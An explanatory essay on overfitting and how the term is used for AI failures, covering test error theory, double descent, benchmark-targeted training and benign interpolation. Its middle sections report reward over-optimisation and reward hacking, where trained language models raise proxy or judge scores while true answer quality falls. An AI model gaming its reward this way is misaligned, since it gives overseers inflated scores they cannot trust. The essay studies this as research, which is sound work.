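# Overfitting as an analogy for AI failure in new situations

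## Overfitting, and how it became a model for AI failure

Overfitting, a common fault in statistical and machine-learning models, occurs when a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. An overfitted model is often compared to a student who memorises the answers to old exam papers. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this student Extraordinary Ellie and compares her with Inductive Irene, who has a poor memory but is good at picking up patterns. Ellie scores 100% and Irene 90% when the exam reuses old questions, but when the questions are new, Irene may well still score 90% while Ellie may freeze.

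People now use the statistical term "overfitting" more broadly, to explain why an AI system that did well in training and on published tests fails in new situations. Sometimes they are right, but such failures can have several different causes, and people call all of them overfitting.

### Training error and test error

A model, in this sense, is a rule that turns an input into a prediction: a brain scan into "tumour" or "no tumour", a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the predictions match a collection of examples. Training error is the average error on those examples. Write the examples as (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the model as f, and let a loss function ℓ score how bad a single prediction is. Then

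training error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Test error is the average loss on examples that the developers kept out of the fitting. Nobody can compute the average loss over an endless stream of further examples from the same source, so test error serves as an estimate of it. Statisticians call that source a distribution and describe it by how probable each kind of example is. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

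The standard theory makes the strong assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Without it, according to Dive into Deep Learning, a sample from one distribution gives no basis for predictions about another unless we also know how the two are related.

Under this assumption, a held-out test set works because the model no longer changes once training is over. It gets each test example wrong with the same unknown probability, like a toss of a biased coin, and its error rate over many examples settles near that probability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the difference. With N test examples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), whatever the size of the model. For 10,000 examples,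 the measured rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

Training error has no such guarantee, because training picks the model after looking at the examples. If you toss a thousand fair coins ten times each and keep the one with the most heads, its record doesn't help predict its next toss. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, attributes the problem to the failure of the usual statistical results when a model is evaluated on its training data.

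Theorists can rescue a guarantee only by covering every model that training might have picked, all at once. For a finite set of H candidates, Zhao derives a margin of

√[(ln 2H + ln 1/δ) / 2N],

where δ is the risk of being wrong that one will accept. At a 5% risk and 10,000 examples, a thousand candidates widen the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3, which is a modest price. Now try a network with a million parameters of sixteen bits each. It is one of 2^16,000,000 possible networks, and the formula gives a margin of about 24, on a scale where an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound has become useless. It doesn't follow that the network predicts badly, only that low training error is no evidence either way and somebody has to look at held-out data.

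### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

How much freedom should a model have? The classical answer begins by splitting the error. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and fitting a model to each. Bias is how far the average prediction of all these models lies from the truth. Variance is how much their predictions scatter from one training set to the next. When the loss is the squared error,

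expected error = bias² + variance + σ²,

where σ² is the noise in the outcomes themselves, which no model can remove.

The trade-off is the further claim that bias falls and variance rises as models become more flexible. A stiff model, such as a straight line fitted to curved data, changes little from sample to sample, so its variance is low, but it is wrong in the same way every time, which is called underfitting. A very flexible model can follow any shape, so its bias is low, but it also fits the random quirks of its particular sample, so its variance is high. Adding the falling bias to the rising variance gives a U-shaped curve for test error, which falls while added flexibility captures real structure and rises once it fits noise. Training error keeps falling throughout.

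Nannen (2010), in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, calls this the paradox of overfitting. The models describe their examples better and better until the error on the test set turns "catastrophically bad". A similar pattern appears during a single training run. Practitioners use a learning curve, which plots error on training and held-out examples against training steps, to look for the point where the held-out error starts to rise. Physicists still check their neural networks this way, as in *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026).

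The decomposition is an identity for squared error, so it always holds, but the trade-off can fail. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) shows it failing for one of the simplest methods in statistics, which predicts the outcome at a point by averaging the outcomes of the k nearest training points. A smaller k makes the model more flexible. If the test reuses the training inputs with fresh noise in the outcomes, k = 1 has no bias, because each point is its own nearest neighbour, and increasing k lowers variance and raises bias, as the textbooks describe.

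A new input is some distance from its nearest neighbour in the training data, so predicting from that neighbour alone adds bias. In Curth's simulation, with 100 training points and five input variables, bias and variance both fell as k rose from 1 to 10, so there was no tradeoff between them over that range. An intermediate k predicted best even without noise. Curth argues that statisticians formed much of their intuition by studying predictions at inputs already in the training data, whereas machine learning is almost entirely about predictions at new ones.

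*Deep Double Descent* (2019) documents that a neural network's test error can fall, rise, and then fall again as the network grows, instead of following a U-shaped curve.

### Four points and two curves

Suppose the true relationship is y = x, and someone measures y at four values of x with small errors, getting (0, 0.1), (1, 0.9), (2, 2.1) and (3, 2.9). Least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, gives y = 0.96x + 0.06. This line misses every point, by 0.08 on average. The cubic y = 0.1 + x/3 + 3x²/5 − 2x³/15 goes through all four points, so its training error is zero. Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation.

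| x | Truth | Cubic | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 4.86 |

Between x = 0 and x = 3, the cubic stays close to the truth. It is off by 0.1 at two of the midpoints and exactly right at the third, and its error never exceeds about 0.12, roughly the size of the measurement errors. The line is more accurate, but only a careful test would show this within that range. The cubic's error grows to 1.5 at x = 4 and 4.9 at x = 5, so a test has to go beyond x = 3 to show how badly the cubic fits.

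Classroom examples of overfitting tend to be easier to detect. Boston University's *Generalization* has a ninth-degree polynomial with zero training error that is visibly "wiggly" between the points, so a few new examples from the same range are enough to reveal the problem, though the cubic would pass that test.

Infinitely many curves pass through these four points, and the points alone don't determine which curve is right at x = 5. The method's choice depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. A preference for straight lines is an inductive bias, and here it happens to be a good one. Some such preference is unavoidable. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, set out the "no free lunch" theorem, which covers yes-or-no predictions from m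 examples when there are X possible inputs. For any learning method, there is some task for which a perfect predictor exists but the method's expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2X), which is barely better than guessing when X is much larger than m.

### Two gaps and a spoiled test

Call the training distribution P and the new one Q. Then

error on Q − training error = (error on P − training error) + (error on Q − error on P).

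The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is the shift gap, the extra error that appears when a model moves from the training distribution to a different one. Any difference between the two distributions counts as a distribution shift. The equation is true by arithmetic, because the error on P cancels, but people disagree about which gap explains a particular system's failure.

For the cubic, we can use the three midpoints to represent P and the single point x = 5 to represent Q, and measure error as the average distance from the true line. Training error is 0, error on P is about 0.07, and error on Q is 4.9. The generalisation gap is therefore about 0.07, and the shift gap, about 4.83, accounts for nearly all of the error on Q.

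Yet the cause of that failure is plain overfitting. If the four measurements had been exact, the curve through them would have been the straight line, and the prediction at x = 5 would have been 5. The cubic fitted errors of 0.1 along with the pattern, and by x = 5 it had multiplied them by 49.

Suppose the true relationship changes instead of the model, so that y = x up to x = 3 and y stays flat after that. The sensible least-squares line still predicts 4.86 at x = 5, where the right answer is now 3. Overfitting did not cause this error, and no method could have inferred the bend from those four points. The decomposition therefore shows where the error occurs but not why. A large shift gap can come from a model that fitted noise or from one that did everything right on the evidence it had.

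Measuring either bracket needs a reliable estimate of the error on P, and that estimate can itself be wrong. The Hoeffding argument requires a model that does not depend on the test examples. That independence is lost if some of those examples leak into the training data or, less obviously, if developers look at a test score, change the model, and test again. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, compares the general danger to a cartoon in which scientists test so many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne that one eventually appears significant. A second Google post on the subject describes the same problem in machine-learning competitions. When a team modifies its entry in response to a leaderboard score, the entry comes to depend on the hidden data, and its public score can then keep rising while its true performance does not improve.

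People can overfit to a test without seeing any of its questions. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, points out that knowing whether you did better than before is enough information to overfit on, which is why competition organisers keep a further private test set for the final ranking. Lecturers at the University of British Columbia teach that the golden rule of machine learning is that test data must not influence training in any way, and they compare breaking it to cheating in an exam. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, though, which covers over a hundred contests on the competition site Kaggle, found surprisingly little overfitting from repeated use of a test in practice.

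If a spoiled test underestimates the error on P, it makes the generalisation gap look too small and the shift gap too large by the same amount. Someone who sees the system fail in use will then blame changed conditions for some of the error that a sound test would have detected.

So there are three separate gaps: between training examples and new examples of the same kind, between a public test and a new version of it, and between training conditions and different conditions.

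### Two meanings of one word

Part of the confusion comes from the word "overfitting" itself. According to *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), it commonly means both fitting the data more closely than one should expect to and predicting badly as a consequence. Stanford HAI's *What is Overfitting?* gives a typical definition, in which a model memorises its training data too closely and as a result does poorly on new data. For a long time few people minded the double meaning, because fitting too closely seemed to cause bad predictions. But deep learning networks that fit noisy training data almost perfectly can still predict very well. Bartlett and colleagues call this "benign overfitting", using "overfitting" in its literal sense of close fitting.

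Curth considers the phrase "benign overfitting" a contradiction, because the dictionary sense of overfitting already includes harm. Curth proposes using "interpolation" for an exact fit to the training data and keeping "overfitting" for a fit that damages prediction. This is a good remedy because it replaces a dispute about words with a question researchers can investigate, which is when interpolation hurts prediction.

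Some people also use "overfitting" more loosely for any large generalisation gap, which is misleading too. A model with no training error and 5% test error has a larger gap than one with 10% error on both, but it is the better model. Dive into Deep Learning makes the same point about deep networks, the best of which often do far better on training data than on held-out data. The gap matters only to the extent that closing it would lower the test error.

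*What is overfitting?* (2021), a philosophy abstract, divides the concept differently, into two notions. One compares a model's training error with its test error. The other compares models, and counts a model as overfitted when a simpler one would have generalised better in the same context. On this account, benign overfitting is puzzling only to someone who holds the second notion and expects simpler models to generalise better.

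None of these definitions mentions a change of conditions, though in everyday use the word often implies one. Some astronomers have asked for a separate term, because they train models on simulated skies and then apply them to real ones. A model may come to rely on a quirk of the simulation and still pass any test on fresh simulated data. *Building Trustworthy Machine Learning Models for Astronomy* (2021) takes up a proposal by Ntampaka and Vikhlinin to call such a model "overspecialized" and to keep "overfit" for one that has learned the noise in its training data. The new term is not widely used, but the distinction is the one between the two brackets above.

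### From statistics to AI in use

Overfitting became a way of talking about AI failure largely through the benchmark, a shared set of test questions with a fixed method of scoring. In its summary of a book by Moritz Hardt, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the recipe as splitting the data into training and test sets, allowing anything on the training set, ranking models on the test set, and letting their builders compete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how such tests grew from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models, so that a new method is now accepted mostly for beating the best existing score.

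A field that measures progress on held-out data will naturally describe its disappointments as overfitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' charge that researchers themselves overfit to benchmarks over time by building models that exploit quirks of the data. This charge extends the textbook meaning of overfitting, in which an algorithm adjusts parameters, to a community of people choosing which models to keep.

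Gal, who advised the British government taskforce that became the country's AI Safety Institute, applies the idea to safety testing. Gal imagines a contest for AI systems that write cooking instructions, in which the organisers publish a list of safety questions, such as whether to take chips out of boiling oil with your fingers, and later score the entries on that same list. Every entrant makes sure its system answers those questions correctly, so every system appears to pose no risk, but the scores don't show how any of them will answer a new question. *Overfitting*, from Google's course for beginners, makes the broader point by comparing an overfit model to an invention that performs well in the lab but is worthless in the real world.

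Spelled out, the analogy pairs each part of the statistical picture with a part of an AI system's life.

| In statistics | For an AI system in use |
|---|---|
| Training set | Everything that shaped the system before release: its text and images, its practice tasks, the scores and human ratings that steered it |
| Test set | Benchmarks and the developer's evaluations before release |
| Fresh examples | Whatever users and surroundings present after release |

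The first two rows fit fairly well, but the third is a problem. In the textbook, fresh examples come from P, the same source as the training set, which is what justifies expecting a good test score to hold up. In deployment, what users submit may not resemble the training data. Gal, like many in the field, uses "test time" as another name for deployment, which obscures this difference. Google lists the conditions for expecting good generalisation, including that the examples are independent, come from the same distribution, and do not drift over time. All of these conditions can fail in a system's first week of public use. If the system then fails, the cause may lie in either bracket of the decomposition or in a spoiled test, and the analogy alone is not enough to tell which.

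The analogy is also strained because a single error rate doesn't distinguish between ways of being wrong. CeSIA's *Goal Misgeneralization*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, contrasts the conventional view of overfitting with an alternative that Mikulik drew in 2019, in which a system's competence and its goals generalise separately and need to be measured separately.

People who have considered the analogy tend to hold one of four views. Some take it almost literally and argue that developers have fitted AI systems to their training tasks and benchmarks at the expense of everything else. Many deep learning theorists reply that large networks do not overfit in the textbook way, since they can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well on new data. Others blame the changed conditions. A model can get every new example right when the examples resemble its training data, yet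 rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer there but not in general. Ordinary test data may not reveal the difference between this model and one that doesn't use the shortcut. Finally, some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, expect abilities to carry over to new situations but think goals may not. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* attributes this failure mainly to causes other than overfitting.

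## The view that AI systems are overfitted to their training tasks and tests

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was very confusing how AI models could do extremely well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed to lag far behind. The interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, is the main statement of the view that developers have overfitted AI systems to their training tasks and to public tests.

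Sutskever gave the example of a coding assistant asked to fix a bug. The model agrees that the bug is there, apologises, and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and this can repeat indefinitely. A human programmer with the same test scores would be very unlikely to do this.

Sutskever suggested, half-seriously, that reinforcement learning might make models too single-minded to manage basic things. Most of the argument depends on his other possible explanation, which concerns how developers choose what to train models on.

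### How developers come to train for the tests

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first and broadest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Sutskever says developers hardly have to decide which text to use, because they use all of it. That text covers whatever people have written about, and almost nobody wrote it with an AI benchmark in mind.

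In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers give the model a task, let it make many attempts, score each attempt with an automatic grader, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical coding task. The model gets a software project that fails some automatic checks and edits the code, then the grader reruns the checks. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of bug fixes, has the same format.

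Somebody has to build each of these tasks, usually for between $200 and $2,000, and many kinds of work are unsuitable. Each task needs a grader that can recognise success, and a lot of useful work has none. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a project's checks, but the checks can't detect which are better designed. The model must also succeed sometimes and fail sometimes, because common training methods compare good and bad attempts at the same task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent.

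Benchmarks, on the other hand, meet these conditions almost by construction, as Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, points out in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. That makes it tempting to model training tasks on them. In Sutskever's account, a team that wants its next model to look good on release day asks what training would help with the tests everyone will look at, then builds tasks of that sort. He thinks people do this inadvertently. Karpathy writes that "training on the test set is a new art form," though the training material is only made to resemble the benchmark and doesn't include its actual items. The usual name for this is benchmaxxing, or more plainly benchmark-targeted training.

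The fitting therefore happens in two rounds. An algorithm adjusts the model to score well on the training tasks, and people adjust those tasks so that the model scores well on the benchmarks. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and Patel joked that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers". The second round resembles a Kaggle team repeatedly changing its entry in response to a leaderboard, except that AI developers can usually read the benchmark questions too.

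The choice of tasks also began to matter more during 2025. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Karpathy's judgement that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks took computing power meant for pretraining and produced most of that year's progress. If that is right, a growing share of what models could do came from the stage in which people choose the training tasks.

It is hard to know from outside how often laboratories choose training tasks to match the tests. Sutskever was partly passing on what he had heard. Barber and Denain offer some evidence that this happens, reporting that companies use the same environments for training and benchmarking, and that one firm pays bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. But their interviewees also describe laboratories choosing tasks for their commercial value, with rapid growth in office work such as expense reports,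 spreadsheets and customer records. Training a model to do work that customers want done isn't gaming the tests. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, calls the apparent gains an unknown mixture of real general ability, hidden contamination (test items that end up in the training data) and benchmaxxing. Measuring the proportions requires fresh versions of the benchmarks.

### The student with 10,000 hours of practice

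Sutskever explained the rest of the argument by comparing two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve algorithmic puzzles against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques, and becomes one of the best. The other enjoys the contests, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does really well. When asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second. Sutskever agreed and said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate variations.

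This student has a different problem from Extraordinary Ellie, who froze when the exam questions were new. A top competitor regularly solves new contest problems, so the generalisation gap, measured on fresh problems of the same kind, would be close to zero. The student may lack the other qualities that make a good software engineer, which is a shift gap in the terms of the decomposition.

"Overfitting" can still be the right word for this view if we count kinds of task instead of individual problems. A million contest problems are a large sample of contest problems but only one example of programming work. A developer who trains a model on twenty kinds of task and hopes it will handle office work in general has, by this count, twenty training examples. If the model excels at all twenty and fails at the twenty-first, it has generalised badly from a small sample, even if it does well on new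 problems of the familiar kinds. This seems to me the best way to read Sutskever, though it isn't quite textbook overfitting, because developers don't sample kinds of task at random but pick ones that are easy to grade or close to a benchmark.

The student with 100 hours of practice probably does better later because anyone who gets that good that fast is talented. Sutskever himself credits this student with the "it" factor. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the other student's 10,000 hours did any harm. With only 100 hours of practice, that student might have had a worse contest record and the same career. Heavy practice makes a contest score a poor guide to general ability, but Sutskever suggests that it also makes the student worse at other things only in his half-serious explanation that training narrows the model.

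### Reward over-optimisation

Researchers have measured a related problem called reward over-optimisation, in which a system is trained against an imperfect score until the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. This matters most for tasks where answers cannot be checked automatically. For these, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its output as the score.

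The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on a proxy and checked the results against the gold score.

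They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they tracked how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it started, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, and its square root d. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold scores followed two curves:

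best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the later damage, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

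For illustration, suppose that α = 1, β = 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. At n = 60,000, KL is about 10, so d is 3.16 and the gold score is 3.16 × (1 − 0.25 × 3.16), or 0.66.

| n | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

From n = 100 onwards, someone who sees only the proxy score would think the answers were still getting better.

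Results for individual questions are messier than the smooth curves, which appear only in averages over many questions. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a muddled sentence about potholes. The gold model rated it slightly above the sponge, so the gold model clearly makes mistakes too.

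Larger proxies did better, with β falling smoothly as they grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference to the gold score, but going through the same comparisons four times made none. These results resemble overfitting, which Gao and colleagues suggest treating as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample.

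The parallel is weaker when we consider why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. The answers with the highest scores are then partly lucky. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy should be about 1 point above average in quality. Expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't make the curve turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to optimisation pushing answers away from those the proxy was trained on, to where what it learned no longer holds. On their account, the downturn is mostly a shift gap in the reward model, caused by the optimisation itself. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

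A flawed proxy produces a rise and fall in true quality only when its errors favour the answers that optimisation tends to find. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere ranks answers exactly as true quality does, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the best of n answers under such a proxy does no systematic harm.

### Newer measurements

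The models in the 2022 experiments were small and are now old. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n part with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL, grows only with the logarithm of M. A developer who keeps increasing the optimisation will therefore soon exceed the amount that the data makes safe.

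Many developers now use rubrics instead of a single learned score. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and a language model acting as judge decides which ones the answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks, using both the judge from training and a stronger one. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have moved in the same direction. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping a random part of the rubric at each step, a method adapted from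 standard remedies for overfitting, reduced the science decline to between 16 and 18 points.

Training with a better judge helps a good deal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of criteria newly met, according to the training judge, that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge and medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

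The other result is closer to Sutskever's complaint. Even when the model had been trained with the strong judge, panel members who marked answers against the rubric preferred it to the original, while those who judged without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judge had mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out a lot of what makes an answer good, as a programming contest leaves out a lot of what makes a good programmer.

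These experiments are good evidence that fitting a model to an imperfect score can damage the quality the score is meant to measure. They don't measure the effect of the other round of fitting, in which people choose training tasks by looking at benchmarks. Measuring that would require comparing similar models, some whose developers built training tasks around a given test and some whose developers didn't.

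### Would more varied tasks be enough?

Patel suggested that if skill at programming contests doesn't bring good judgement about real software, developers could keep widening the range of training tasks, including ones that call for judgement. Or they could look for a training method in which learning one task improves performance at another, so that they don't have to cover everything.

If each kind of task counts as one training example, training on more kinds should help, just as more data helps with ordinary overfitting. The industry has been doing this. Barber and Denain describe coding environments that include issue trackers and other tools programmers use, and they report growth in office tasks. One of their interviewees said that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, which suggests that which kinds of task are added matters as much as how many.

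Sutskever says in the interview that the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argues that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

That comparison confuses overfitting with needing a lot of data. Patel separated the two by asking, as its own question, why models need so much more data than people. Suppose a quick learner's error on new examples is 10/n after n examples, and a slow learner's is 1,000/n. To reach an error of 1 per cent, the quick learner needs 1,000 examples and the slow one needs 100,000. Once it has them, the slow learner is just as reliable, and it would be wrong to call it overfitted. The two faults look alike when data are scarce, because a slow learner that fits its few examples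 exactly will also do badly on new ones. The difference appears when the learner gets more examples.

Evolution complicates the comparison further, since people may not start from nothing. Sutskever grants this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but only after years of using a visual system that evolved over a far longer time. Sutskever doubts that the same explanation works for mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning. This is reasonable, although mathematics may draw on older abilities that evolution did shape. Either way, the argument is about how efficiently people learn, and models would still need more data than a teenager even if laboratories stopped training them for benchmarks.

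### What the view predicts

If developers have fitted their models to public tests, scores should drop on new versions of those tests with the same difficulty and subject matter, and drop most for the developers who targeted the original tests hardest. If the models are also fitted to a limited set of task kinds, they should do much worse on problems unlike anything in their training than on new problems of a familiar kind, and this gap should be smaller for people. Practical usefulness should keep trailing test scores even as both improve. Strong results on new kinds of problems, without special preparation, would count heavily against the view.

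Researchers can distinguish the two versions of the view by training a model further on a fixed set of tasks and testing its other abilities. Those abilities should stay about the same if the training only inflates scores, but if it narrows the model, they should get worse, as the science answers did in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

On this view, training on a new kind of task should improve performance on that kind and do little for the rest. If each addition also improves performance on tasks nobody trained for, then Patel's remedy is working and the problem was too little variety in the training tasks. Sutskever expected otherwise. In November 2025 he predicted that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system that learns as well as a person was still 5 to 20 years away.

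## The view that large networks do not overfit in the textbook way

The claim that AI systems are overfitted relies on the classical expectation that a model flexible enough to fit noise will predict badly. Large neural networks often predict well despite being that flexible, and many deep learning theorists doubt that overfitting in the textbook sense explains their failures.

### Networks that memorise noise

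The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on this data with the usual settings. Because the pictures no longer helped to predict the labels, a network could reduce its training error only by memorising 50,000 separate answers.

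| Network | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised almost all the random labels, but on new pictures they did no better than guessing, which gets 10% right. Training took only slightly longer than with real labels. On ImageNet, a collection of pictures in a thousand classes, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels.

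The random-label experiment rules out the idea that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what a large network can represent. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, training would have failed to fit the random labels if it could reach only a few simple models. The same network, trained in the same way, can memorise pure noise and still gets 86% of new photographs right when the labels are meaningful. A bound that covers every model training might have picked is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

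Regularisers did not explain the networks' good generalisation either. Practitioners use them to discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large parameters or adding cropped copies of each training image. Without these two regularisers, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

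They also randomised only some of the labels. As the proportion of random labels grew, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks learned the remaining pattern while memorising the wrong labels.

### Why test error can fall twice

In classical theory, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as models grow. *Deep Double Descent* found that it falls again as networks grow larger still. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit all its training examples. Belkin and colleagues had drawn attention to the pattern earlier in 2019. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Belkin's group found it in decision trees and other methods as well as neural networks.

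Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Take n training examples and d input variables, all independent and normally distributed, and suppose that when several settings of the weights fit the data exactly, the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. By a standard result, noise in the outcomes then adds this much to the expected test error:

σ² × d/(n − d − 1) when d is below n − 1

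σ² × n/(d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1

For 100 examples the numbers are as follows.

| Input variables (d) | Error added by noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

At the threshold, only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it has to reproduce every measurement error, even if that requires extreme weights. Well past the threshold, infinitely many settings fit, and the one with the smallest weights can fit the same errors through many tiny adjustments. The formula also implies that more data can increase the error. With 110 variables, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the added error from 0.85σ² to 11.1σ², because the extra data bring the model closer to the threshold. *Deep Double Descent* reports neural networks that got worse with more data in the same way.

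This covers only the error caused by noise. If all 1,000 variables matter equally, a model trained on 100 examples recovers about a tenth of the true pattern and predicts badly because it has too little information. Making the model larger than the threshold helps only when the preference for small weights suits the problem.

Researchers disagree about how general the second descent is. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of the simpler methods it results from a poor measure of flexibility, and that with a better measure the curve returns to the classical U shape. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't address deep learning.

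### Fitting noise without harm

A model can reproduce every error in its data and still predict well. The four earlier measurements of y = x provide an example. The least-squares line, y = 0.96x + 0.06, missed them by 0.04, −0.12, 0.12 and −0.04. Another model could equal this line everywhere except at exactly x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, where it jumps by those amounts. Its training error would be zero, so it would have fitted all the noise. But a new input would almost never be exactly one of those four values, and for any other input the model would predict as well as the line.

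Bartlett and colleagues describe interpolating models in these terms, as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that soaks up the noise. In *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020), Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked out when linear regression behaves this way. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in k directions and only weakly in many others, and let R be, roughly, the number of weak directions. Up to a constant factor, noise then adds

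σ² × (k/n + n/R)

to the test error. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, that is 0.02σ², which is hardly noticeable. With only 1,000 weak directions it is about σ², and the overfitting is no longer benign. The noise needs somewhere to go, so harmless interpolation requires far more weak directions than examples.

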